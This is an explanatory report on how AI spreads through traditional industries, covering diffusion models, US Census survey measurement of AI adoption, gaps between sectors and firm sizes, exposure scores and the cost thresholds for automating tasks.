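# How AI Spreads Through Traditional Industries: Why Some Sectors Lag and Whether Competition Closes the Gap

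## What counts as adopting AI, and how do new technologies spread?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computer techniques for tasks that once needed human judgment, such as spotting a fault, forecasting demand or drafting a letter. It has spread unevenly among builders, manufacturers, shops, hauliers, banks and hospitals. Economists treat that spread as a case of technology diffusion, the process by which firms and people take up a new technology or replace an old one with it. Some industries may lag because they have less to gain from AI, because they face costly changes before it pays, or because their managers hold back out of habit. In the last case, competition from faster rivals should push them to adopt it or drive them out of business. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what "adopting AI" means and how new technologies usually spread.

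### What the figures count

A traditional industry is any established industry outside the technology sector, such as banking or construction. The term does not mean backward. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses US Census Bureau survey data, found that finance was among the heaviest users of AI in the United States, close to information and professional services. Manufacturing, retail and wholesale used it less.

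AI comes in several forms. Predictive AI estimates something unknown from past data, such as which machine will fail next or which borrower will default. Generative AI produces new text, images or code in response to a request. Robotics uses software to control machines that move and handle things, and it counts as AI only where the software uses sensor data to choose the machine's actions instead of repeating a fixed routine. A lender that has scored loan applications with predictive models for ten years and a café owner who wrote a menu with a chatbot last week can both truthfully say they use AI.

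The adoption rate is the share of firms in a group that report using AI in a stated period. It can change with the group, the period, and what counts as using AI. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI in the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026. The surveys cover non-farm businesses with employees and ask about the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm whose staff only drafted emails with a chatbot could reasonably answer no. Since then it has asked about AI "in any business function", and this change would explain part of any jump in the rate at that date.

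The adoption rate also depends on how firms are weighted. A firm-weighted rate counts each firm once, and an employment-weighted rate counts each firm by its number of workers. If an industry has nine firms with 10 workers each and one with 910, and only the largest uses AI, the firm-weighted rate is 10% and the employment-weighted rate is 91%.

Neither rate measures depth of use, meaning how many functions, workers and tasks AI covers within a firm that has adopted it. Depth is often low. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American businesses using AI between November 2025 and February 2026 used it in only one to three business functions. About 52% used it in sales and marketing, and 41% in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common uses. A factory that uses AI only to write advertisements therefore counts as an adopter.

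### The S-curve

Plot the share of users of a successful technology against time, and the line usually looks like a stretched S: a slow start, a fast middle and a slow approach to a ceiling. Economists often describe it with the logistic function:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^-(a+bt))

Here p(t) is the share of firms using the technology at time t, measured in years from a chosen date, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The speed depends on b. When b is 1, the curve takes four years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and when b is 0.5, it takes eight. Changing a shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape.

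Adoption can level off below 100%. Bronwyn Hall's survey *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004) shows that electric motors levelled off at about 90% of the power used in American factories, presumably because other motors suited some specialised work better. Technologies also spread at very different speeds. Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2020) revisits the economist Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. The time it took for half of the larger firms in those industries to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

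Under this formula, the share of users, p, grows at any moment by b × p × (1 − p/K) a year, so growth depends on how many firms already use the technology and how far p is below the ceiling, K. Two different explanations of how firms adopt technology can produce a curve of this general shape.

### Learning from users, or waiting for the cost to fall

In the contagion account, firms hold back because they know too little about the technology, and they learn from firms that already use it. Mansfield proposed this reasoning, and the economic historian Paul David (2003) explains it in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. Suppose that managers meet at random, and that each meeting between a user and a non-user converts the non-user with some fixed probability. If a share P of firms has adopted, new adoptions are proportional to P × (1 − P). This product is about 0.02 when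 2% of firms have adopted, 0.25 when half have, and 0.02 again at 98%. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few non-users remain.

David objects that this treats information as something firms come across by chance. Firms can look for information if they expect the search to be worthwhile, and suppliers have good reason to advertise.

His own approach, the threshold account, assumes that every firm knows about the technology and seeks profit, but that firms differ in how much they would gain. Each adopts once its gain exceeds the cost, which falls over time. Take a scheduling system that saves $200 per worker a year and costs a fixed $100,000 a year to run. It pays only for firms with more than 500 workers. When the cost drops to $20,000, firms with more than 100 workers adopt it too, and at $4,000 the threshold is 20 workers. If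 most firms' gains cluster around a middle value, a steadily falling cost leads a few firms to adopt first, then most of the others, then the rest, which again produces an S-curve. David assumed full knowledge to show that long lags can arise without ignorance, and did not claim that real firms are fully informed.

The example also shows why large firms adopt first in the threshold account, since they can spread a fixed cost over more output. Hall reports that most studies find this pattern, with exceptions. One exception is the mechanical reaper, a classic case of a machine supposedly too expensive for small farms. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers in America, helped by local markets and cooperative arrangements for sharing the machine's services. The size threshold falls when small firms can rent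 or share equipment. AI roughly follows the pattern of large firms adopting first. Bonney and colleagues found that AI use follows a J shape across firm sizes, with firms of 250 or more workers the most likely users. Cheap monthly subscriptions may be one reason use doesn't rise steadily with size, since they leave a tiny firm with almost no fixed cost to spread.

If contagion explains late adoption, a late firm is missing out on something that would benefit it, and better information would speed its adoption. In the threshold account, the firm is right to wait, and telling it about AI won't speed adoption until the cost falls or the tools improve. Hall notes that the two mechanisms can operate together, which only reinforces the S-shaped adoption curve.

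Cabral argues in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* that the adoption curve alone cannot distinguish between two explanations of how a technology spreads, and he proposes looking at depth, the average use per adopter. If the users who gain most adopt first, average use should fall as less keen users adopt. If adoption depends on who happens to hear of the technology, late adopters resemble early ones and average use should stay level. Both predictions assume that a technology is no more useful to one firm because others have it. AI tools also improve so quickly that depth may rise among all users at once and hide either pattern.

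Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, is more hopeful that the adoption curve can show how a technology spreads, because contagion, social pressure and learning from others' results each leave a distinct "footprint" on its shape. Detecting these footprints takes a long, consistent data series, but the American series on AI adoption began only in October 2023 and changed its question two years later. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, found only a few quantitative diffusion models specific to AI. One of the related studies they list, by Dahlke and colleagues, applied a contagion-type model to more than 380,000 enterprises in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

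### Hybrid corn

Zvi Griliches was the first economist to measure a technology's spread in this way. He studied hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and which yields more than ordinary corn. *Hybrid Corn* (1957) fitted the logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 31 American states and 132 smaller districts. This reduced the data for each place to three numbers: a speed, a ceiling, and a start date, which he set at the year when hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling.

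The start date, speed and ceiling all differed by state. Iowa started in about 1936, with a speed of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%. Alabama started in about 1948, with a speed of 0.51 and a ceiling of 80%. North Dakota started only about three years after Iowa, but its speed was 0.43 and its ceiling 65%, so an early start did not always lead to a quick or complete switch.

Griliches traced the start dates mainly to suppliers. A hybrid bred for Iowa did poorly in Alabama's climate, so breeders had to develop seed region by region. Seed companies went first to areas with dense corn planting, where selling was cheap. Southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids before the mid-1940s, and Griliches thought it senseless to blame them for being slow before then. Similarly, if nobody yet sells an AI tool that suits a trade, the trade has a supply problem, whatever its managers' attitudes.

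Griliches tied both the speed of adoption and its ceiling to profit. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids raised yields by roughly 15 to 20% almost everywhere, which meant 9 to 12 extra bushels an acre on land that yielded 60, but only 3 or 4 on land that yielded 20. Farmers switched faster where the gain per acre was larger and where each farm grew more corn. These two factors also explained a good part of the differences in ceilings, since many farmers on poor land stood to gain nothing or to lose money. He added that ceilings could change when better hybrids arrived.

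Griliches advised taking the excellent fits of his curves with a grain of salt. He chose the ceilings by eye, adjusting each until the plotted points formed a straight line on logistic graph paper, and he left out the data nearest the bottom and top of each curve. David objects that the study describes the path of adoption without modelling farmers' decisions. He says it does not explain why farmers did not switch as soon as the seed appeared, and that it ignores fixed costs.

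Poor corn land and poor farmers usually occurred together, so Griliches conceded that the data could rarely separate the effect of low profits from that of education, status and personality, which sociologists had used to explain late adoption. His best evidence came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but the land was bad for corn, and adoption was slow there too. He predicted that wherever farmers seemed to pass up a profit, closer study would find the profit smaller than it looked. That was a presumption, and someone who suspects habit or prejudice could presume the opposite. The same ambiguity applies to industries that are slow to adopt AI.

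Griliches also noticed that almost all farmers first tried hybrid seed on part of their corn land and expanded later. Because he counted acres, his curves reflect both how many farmers had adopted the seed and how much of their land they planted with it. An AI adoption rate counts firms, so a firm running its first trial counts the same as one that uses AI throughout its operations.

### Years behind and points behind

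Suppose two industries follow the same curve, with a ceiling of 100%, a speed of 0.5 and a = −4, but the second starts three years after the first. Subtracting one industry's adoption rate from the other's gives the difference in percentage points.

| Year | First industry | Second industry | Gap in points | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 2% | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 27% | 8% | 19 | 3 |
| 9 | 62% | 27% | 35 | 3 |
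| 12 | 88% | 62% | 26 | 3 |
| 15 | 97% | 88% | 9 | 3 |
| 18 | 99% | 97% | 2 | 3 |

The gap in percentage points grows sixfold in six years and then nearly vanishes, although the second industry stays the same number of years behind the first throughout. Someone looking only at that gap would wrongly conclude in year 9 that the second industry was falling ever further behind, and in year 15 that it was catching up fast. Ratios also mislead. The first industry's rate is about four times the second's in year 3 and little more than twice in year 9, so the gap shrinks by that measure while it widens in points. A widening gap in points doesn't prove that an industry will lag permanently. A better measure is how many years ago the leading industry had the other's current adoption rate.

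The lag between two adopters can change over time. By Griliches's figures, Alabama reached 10% of its ceiling about twelve years after Iowa reached 10% of its own. Because Alabama's adoption speed was half Iowa's, the lag at 90% was between sixteen and seventeen years. A lower ceiling makes part of the gap permanent, but this is hard to detect in early data. While adoption is low, the logistic formula is close to K × e^(a+bt), in which a lower ceiling and a later start have the same effect. At a speed of 0.5, an industry with half the ceiling looks at first just like one that began 1.4 years late. The two curves become distinguishable only as the industry with the lower ceiling nears its limit. Fewer than a fifth of American businesses were using AI in spring 2026, so in many industries it may still be too early to tell a lower ceiling from a later start.

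Even a temporary lag can do harm. Griliches feared that new techniques would widen income differences between regions, because they reached good farming areas first and were more profitable there. Firms that compete for the same customers face a more direct danger, because early adopters may take business from the others during the lag.

An industry's adoption rate can therefore catch up in two ways. Managers who held back may adopt after all, because the tools have become cheaper, because they have learned from a neighbour, or because their rivals' use has made their own more worthwhile, which economists call strategic complements. Alternatively, firms without AI may lose business to firms with it, shrink and eventually close. Economists call this movement of sales and workers towards more productive firms reallocation. If 20 of 100 firms use AI and 20 of the others shut down, the adoption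 rate rises from 20% to 25% without any firm adopting it. The contagion and threshold accounts leave out reallocation because they only cover when each firm in a fixed set will adopt. To tell the two apart, researchers have to track the same firms from year to year and include the ones that disappear.

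## How many firms use AI, and how far apart are the industries?

In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of American businesses with employees used AI, up from 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025. These figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, as compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The survey runs every two weeks and reaches enough firms to compare industries. Other estimates from late 2025 and 2026 range from 18% to 78%, mostly because they count different things. The size of the gap between industries also depends on what is counted.

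### How the Census survey works

Each year the U.S. Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so it contacts each firm every twelve weeks. The sample leaves out crop and livestock farms, railways, the postal service, religious organisations and government.

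The survey is voluntary, and most firms don't respond. The Bureau added a longer set of AI questions in the winter of 2025–26, and Bonney and colleagues report that about 10% of the sample responded, or roughly 117,000 businesses. The Bureau weights the answers to make up for uneven response by state, sector and size, so it can correct for a shortage of small builders in the replies, for example. But weighting can't correct the bias that arises if small builders who use AI are more likely to reply than those who don't.

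Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 10 to 11% of respondents in late 2025 did not know whether their firm used AI. The Bureau counts these firms in the total, which lowers the adoption rate. If they used AI at the same rate as the other firms, the 18% that Allen reports for the end of 2025 would be about 20%.

Figures for single industries fluctuate because each survey goes to a different panel. The health care rate rose from 18.1% to 21.4% between two consecutive surveys in November 2025, but it is unlikely that so many firms adopted AI in two weeks. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts the standard errors for sectors at 1 to 3 percentage points, so a reported rate can easily be 2 points away from the true one, and sometimes 5. Twelve-week averages are more reliable because they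 include all six panels.

### Leading and lagging industries

The Bureau sorts firms by a two-digit industry code, such as 51 for information, 52 for finance and 54 for professional services. It counts a firm that operates in several sectors once in the national rate and leaves it out of every sector's rate. The sector rates therefore describe the more specialised firms in each industry, and the firms left out are probably large on average.

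| Sector | Firms using AI | All businesses at that time | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 19.8% | Closed 3 May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 19.8% | Closed 3 May 2026 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | about 33% | about 18% | Late 2025 |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | 24.6% | Two weeks to 4 October 2026 |
| Retail trade | about 14% | 19.8% | Closed 3 May 2026 |
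| Manufacturing | about 12% | about 18% | Late 2025 |

The May figures come from the Census Bureau, the October figures from Kent Applied, and the professional services figure from Allen. The manufacturing rate is calculated from Allen's statement that the new question wording of November 2025 raised it by 7.5 points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 5% to about 12%. Because the rows come from different dates, each is best compared with the national rate beside it.

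The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which also charts the national results for November 2025 to February 2026, places the physical industries of agriculture, transport and construction among those with the lowest AI use, and education and finance among those with the highest. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that wholesalers were also adopting AI more slowly than the economy as a whole.

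Health care has a reputation for adopting AI late, and it still trails information and finance, but its adoption rate is now about the national average. A research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, covered in TechTarget's *Healthcare AI adoption lags behind other sectors*, found it behind those two sectors from September 2023 to May 2025. Its lead over the national rate averaged 2.9 points in the first twelve weeks of the new wording and 1.8 points from July to October 2026, then fell below half a point in the next two surveys. Within the sector, nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Allen points out that the official classification puts drug makers in manufacturing and life-science research firms in professional services, although both probably use AI heavily.

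AI use also varies with firm size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys to 4 October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more workers used AI, compared with 33.5% of firms with 100 to 249 workers and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. The rate barely varied among firms with fewer than 50 workers. It was lowest, at 21.1%, for firms with five to nine workers and slightly higher, at 23.3%, for those with one to four, which gives the J shape described earlier.

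Differences in AI use by industry and by firm size reinforce each other. Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Comparing a big bank with a small shop therefore mixes the gap between industries with the gap between large and small firms.

### Why the estimates run from 18% to 78%

| Estimate | What it counts | Period |
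|---|---|---|
| 10% | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 |
| 18% | Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| 23% | Firms whose workers use AI for work tasks | Same survey, looking back six months |
| 32% | Workers employed at firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| 41% | Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 |
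| More than 50% | Firms paying for AI, by card and payment records | September 2026 |
| 78% | Workers employed at firms whose executives report AI use | November 2025 |

The difference between the first two rows comes almost entirely from a change in the survey question. Goldschlag notes that the Census rate was 10% in September 2025, under the old wording, and 17.3% in November, under the new one. Allen calculates that the rate rose by 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%, but more than doubled in manufacturing. A plausible reason is that factories were using AI in the office and not on the production line. Professional services firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old question and less than three times as likely under the new one, but the gap between them widened from 18 to 21 percentage points.

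In October 2026, following a presidential order, the Bureau adopted a third wording. It now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as Willison reports, and gives new examples. The national rate dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with this wording and reached 25.0% in the next. The health care rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%. Both changes are within the survey's usual noise, so it is too early to say whether the new term confuses respondents, but 4 October is the last date with figures directly comparable to those from the preceding eleven months.

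Weighting explains the next step, from 18% to 32%. According to figures in Allen's note, firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95% of American firms but employ about 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. Combining those shares with Willison's rates by size, and taking 23% as the rate for all firms under 50, gives this for autumn 2026:

- Counting firms: 0.95 × 23% + 0.026 × 27.9% + 0.015 × 33.5% + 0.009 × 40.7% = about 23%
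- Counting workers: 0.266 × 23% + 0.076 × 27.9% + 0.097 × 33.5% + 0.562 × 40.7% = about 34%

The firms are identical in both lines. The true employment-weighted rate is probably higher still, because the very largest firms use AI more than the others in the top group.

The rate is higher still when workers are surveyed. Allen cites the Real-Time Population Survey, a household survey in which about 41% of the workforce reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. The figure was 63% in finance and 62% in professional services. In manufacturing it rose by 14.5 percentage points in a year, a 58% increase, which puts it near 40%. Manufacturing's rate is therefore about two-thirds of finance's when measured by workers, but less than half when measured by firms.

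Bonney and colleagues found some firms that reported no AI use although their workers used it, and others that reported AI use although their workers did not. Their Census survey is hard to reconcile with the household survey. In the Census survey, firms where anybody uses AI for work employ 41% of workers. If 41% of all workers use generative AI, as in the household survey, everyone in those firms would have to be a user, which is not credible. Either the people who fill in the Census form miss much of their colleagues' AI use, or workers overstate their own.

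Executives report the highest rates of AI use. Based on senior leaders' responses to a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in November 2025, Allen reports that about 78% of workers were at firms using AI, and about 54% were at firms using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Atlanta survey also supplies the US data for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues. That study of executives in four countries found that 69% of firms used AI.

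The mix of firms cannot be the main reason the Atlanta figure (78%) is so much higher than the Census figure (18%). Allen attributes a considerable share of the gap to it, since large firms supply 27% of the Atlanta answers and 2% of the Census ones. But the Census rate weighted by employment was 32%, so counting workers instead of firms accounts for only 14 of the 60 points. The rest must come from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that executives may know of uses that other respondents don't, that Census respondents may still think the question refers only to substantial use after years of narrow wording, and that leaders may feel some pressure to say their firms use AI.

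Payment records can measure AI use without a survey. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, checks which of its business customers pay AI companies. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half did in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and they may well be quicker than most to buy software. Ramp's index also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other programs. Its industry ranking is close to the Census ranking at the top, with information first and finance just behind. Construction and hospitality are at the bottom. Manufacturing and retail rank above health care, the reverse of the Census order, possibly because clinics often get AI as part of their medical software, which Ramp would not count.

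The Census rates are still the best guide to how far industries lag because they cover every sector with one method, though they are probably too low. The executives' answers are more useful as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI.

### How much the adopters use it

Firms and workers that have adopted AI often use it only lightly. Most adopting firms confine AI to three or fewer business functions, as the previous section noted, and Bonney and colleagues found that 65% limit generative AI to three or fewer kinds of task, most commonly writing. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% used it daily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), based on a household survey, reports that among people who use AI at work, 24% had used it every day of the previous week and 30% had not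 used it at all that week.

That depth can change fast. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of its chatbot that OpenAI sells to large organisations. OpenAI employed or paid all five researchers. They measured output in tokens, or word fragments, and found that total output in March 2026 was about seven times its June 2025 level. Output from customers who had already signed up by June 2025 was roughly four times its earlier level, so they accounted for about half of the increase.

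An adoption rate would miss that half, since those firms were users at both the start and the end. Token counts have their own weakness, because a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens for the same amount of useful work. The customers are also unrepresentative. Chatterji and colleagues matched a sample of them to American public companies and found that these customers were larger and more valuable than companies without an account, and spent more on research, sales and administration. Some companies without an account may use a rival's product.

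Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) use a much stricter standard for adoption in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They extracted every paragraph with an AI-related keyword from the annual reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, filed with the securities regulator from 2016 to 2025. They then had a language model score each company from 1 to 5 and checked the scores by hand. A company that scores 1 shows no sign of using AI. A company that scores 4 has AI in full operation and expects financial results from it, and for one that scores 5, AI is central to its strategy and used throughout its operations. The advantage of these reports is that the law forbids materially false statements in them.

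In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Of the 76 technology companies, 62% scored 4 or 5, which implies that only about 14% of the others did. About two-thirds of the companies scoring 5 were in technology, so about 4% of companies outside it scored 5. Adoption outside technology was speeding up only slowly.

The size of that gap depends partly on how Yu and colleagues measured it. They moved Amazon out of retailing and Tesla out of car making and into technology, so two heavy AI users no longer count toward their traditional industries. They also relied on annual reports, which companies write for investors, and an insurer that uses AI to sort claims may not think that worth mentioning. Still, 35% of firms with 250 or more workers told the Census in late March 2026 that they used AI in some function. Far fewer of America's biggest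 traditional companies say they run AI at scale and expect to make money from it.

Yu and colleagues also compared the scores with financial results. Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling and then rising as scores increased, and companies with AI in production or deeply built in had higher margins. Revenue per worker and capital spending showed no significant link with adoption. These are correlations, and profitable companies may find it easier to pay for AI.

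### Do firms do what they expect to do?

The Census survey also asks whether a business expects to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper of July 2026, compares those expectations with what later happened. TechInformed (2026) reports that firms were too optimistic at first. In the third quarter of 2023, their plans implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their expectations were nearly accurate. Just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

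Goldschlag also found that planned use began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use accelerated.

The totals can match even if individual firms predicted poorly. In the winter survey, 21.6% of businesses nationally expected to use AI, 56.2% did not, and 22.2% were unsure. Some of the unsure firms must have adopted AI since then, so some that expected to use it presumably did not, and the two groups offset each other in the total.

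Firms' plans don't clearly show that slow industries are closing the gap. In November 2025, firms in manufacturing, wholesale and education expected AI use to rise by 5 to 6 percentage points within six months, compared with about 3 points in finance and professional services, which would have narrowed the gap. But in the survey that closed in May 2026, firms expected use to rise from 34% to 39% in finance and from 14% to 17% in retail, which would widen the gap between those two industries.

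### From points to years

Finance led retail by 20 percentage points in that May survey. As argued earlier, a better measure of the gap is how long ago finance was at retail's current rate of 14%. We can't look that up, because finance first passed 14% while the Bureau was still asking the narrower question, and there are no comparable figures from before November 2025. The S-curve formula gives an estimate.

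Rearranged, the logistic function says that ln(p / (K − p)) rises by b each year, where p is the share of firms using AI, K is the ceiling and ln is the natural logarithm. Assume that every firm will eventually use AI, so that K is 100%. The national rate then gives the speed:

- November 2025: ln(0.173 / 0.827) = −1.56
- October 2026: ln(0.246 / 0.754) = −1.12

The difference is 0.44 over 0.88 of a year, so b is about 0.5 a year. Applying the same formula to the two industries gives:

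- Finance: ln(0.339 / 0.661) = −0.67
- Retail: ln(0.14 / 0.86) = −1.82

They are 1.15 apart, which is a lag of about 2.3 years at a rate of 0.5 a year. By the same method, manufacturing was about 2.6 years behind professional services in late 2025.

At this speed, half of American businesses would use AI around the end of 2028, which would be quick by past standards. Goldschlag notes that the share of employed Americans who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, and that only 12% of manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot. A chatbot subscription is far easier to set up than a robot, though.

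The 2.3-year estimate is rough. If each industry's true rate of AI use were a percentage point or two away from the reported one, the lag could be from 1.9 to 2.6 years. The assumed speed of adoption affects the estimate more. Allen's figures show that finance went from about 7% to about 17% in the year to September 2025 under the old question, which implies a b of about 0.9. If both industries moved at that pace, retail would be only 1.2 years behind.

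The estimate also assumes that finance and retail share a ceiling. Lowering that shared ceiling from 100% to 50%, and recalculating the speed to match, has little effect on the lag, which comes out at about 2.5 years. Different ceilings would matter much more. If finance will reach 100% and retail only 50%, and both move at 0.5 a year, retail is just over half a year behind on its own curve and most of the present gap is permanent. If retail's ceiling is 41%, retail is not behind at all, because both industries are a third of the way to their ceilings. Whether a ceiling that low is realistic depends on how much of a shop's work AI can usefully do.

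## Do the lagging industries have less for AI to do?

A chatbot is little help to a roofer, who spends most of the day on a roof, but current AI can do a good part of the reading, writing and checking of figures that takes up most of an insurance clerk's day. If industries differ mainly in how much of their work resembles the clerk's, firms in the lagging ones have less to gain from AI, like Griliches's farmers on poor corn land, and many are right to leave it alone. Adoption in those industries would stop rising at a lower level. Competition wouldn't raise it much, because a roofing firm with AI would have hardly any cost advantage over one without.

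If this is right, AI use should follow the kind of work people do, both between industries and inside firms.

### Scoring an industry's work

Researchers use an exposure score to estimate how well work suits AI. They usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. In the most common method, devised by Eloundou and colleagues, raters judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has 20 tasks, including six that score 1 and eight that score 0.5, its exposure is (6 + 4) / 20 = 0.5.

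*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies a score of this kind to American job advertisements and averages it by industry. The table shows some of the results alongside the adoption rates from the previous section.

| Sector | Exposure score | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 0.584 | 33.9% (May 2026) |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.548 | about 33% (late 2025) |
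| Information | 0.545 | 39.7% (May 2026) |
| Manufacturing | 0.454 | about 12% (late 2025) |
| Construction | 0.397 | among the lowest |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.350 | 27.6% (October 2026) |
| Retail trade | 0.289 | about 14% (May 2026) |

The three sectors with the highest scores are also the heaviest users of AI, as the explanation predicts. The pattern does not hold among the other sectors, where manufacturing scores well above retail but uses no more AI, and health care uses far more than would be expected from its score.

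Retail's score is half of finance's, but a low score should limit depth of use more than the adoption rate. A firm needs only one use to count as an adopter, and even hotels and restaurants score 0.239. If ceilings were proportional to scores, finance would reach 100% and retail only 50%, as in the case described earlier.

Actual use is also well below what the scores suggest is possible. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) compares those scores with Anthropic's data on the share of each occupation's tasks for which people use its AI model, Claude, at work. Software, IT and office occupations lead on both measures, but even they are far below their potential. The share was 12% for machine-tool programmers, 7% for gas plant operators and 5% for construction inspectors. These figures leave out other companies' models, so total AI use is higher.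 Still, if the leading occupations have so much suitable work left, a shortage of it can't be what is holding back most firms today.

Comparisons across countries give the explanation more support. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that national exposure scores alone accounted for 61% to 81% of the variation in three companies' measures of AI use. An extra 0.10 of exposure went with twelve times as much use of Claude per working-age person. That difference is too large to reflect the type of work alone. Countries with many office jobs also tend to be richer and better connected, which would raise AI use anyway.

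### What adopters use it for

Inside firms, AI use does follow the type of work. Adopters use it most in sales and marketing and least in production, distribution and sourcing. In the 2026 supplement to the Census survey, Bonney and colleagues found that the second most common use was strategy and business development, at 45%. Among firms using generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing, 50% to search for information or technical help and 47% to analyse documents. Factories do all of these things, but most factory workers spend little of their day on them.

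The figure for production may be low partly because many of the adopters are consultancies, law firms and agencies, which have no warehouse or production line to use AI in. Only figures split by industry would show how many manufacturers use AI on the factory floor.

### When a task isn't worth automating

Even a task that suits AI may be cheaper to leave to people. Let H be the hours a firm spends on the task each year, w the cost of an hour of labour, s the share of that time AI saves, c the running cost of AI per hour of the task, and F the yearly fixed cost of setting the system up and maintaining it. The yearly gain is:

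H × (s × w − c) − F

This applies the threshold account to a single task, where the system pays for itself only if H is greater than F / (s × w − c).

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied this reasoning to computer vision, AI that interprets images. They give the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did all of this checking would save 0.06 × 5 × $48,000 = $14,400 a year, much less than it would cost to build and run. Across the American economy, they found that the vision tasks worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23% of the wages firms paid for vision tasks. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20% a year, it would take decades for automating vision tasks to become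 economical.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate each task needs to be. It put the share worth automating at about 11% when each firm acts alone. This doesn't show a decline from the 2024 figure, because the 2024 study treated automation as all or nothing and the later one lets firms automate part of a task. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so it is often cheapest to have AI do part of a task and people the rest. This is consistent with the Census answers, in which 66% of firms using AI use it only to assist with tasks.

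Both studies found that the share rises if one supplier builds a system and many firms share it. General AI models now offer this for office work, so a firm that wants help with letters or quotations no longer has to train its own model. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), a set of experiments on tasks like those people do for pay on online platforms, two leading models answered 82.5% correctly for less than $0.25 a task, and a small one answered 78% correctly for about $0.03.

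Invented figures can illustrate the effect. Suppose every worker spends an hour a week, or 50 hours a year, on paperwork, and an hour of labour costs $40. A firm can buy a dedicated system, which connects to its records and needs maintenance, or use a general assistant, whose fixed cost is about 50 hours of someone's time to learn it and set it up.

| | Dedicated system | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
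| Fixed cost a year | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of paperwork time saved | 50% | 25% |
| Running cost per hour of paperwork | $1 | $1 |
| Ten-person firm, 500 hours | loses $40,500 | gains $2,500 |
| Thousand-person firm, 50,000 hours | gains $900,000 | gains $448,000 |
| Break-even | 2,632 hours, or 53 workers | 222 hours, or 5 workers |

The general assistant is worth its cost to the small firm even though it saves only half as much time as the dedicated system. The large firm still does better with the dedicated system, so cheap general models can lead small firms to adopt AI without closing the gap in how deeply small and large firms use it.

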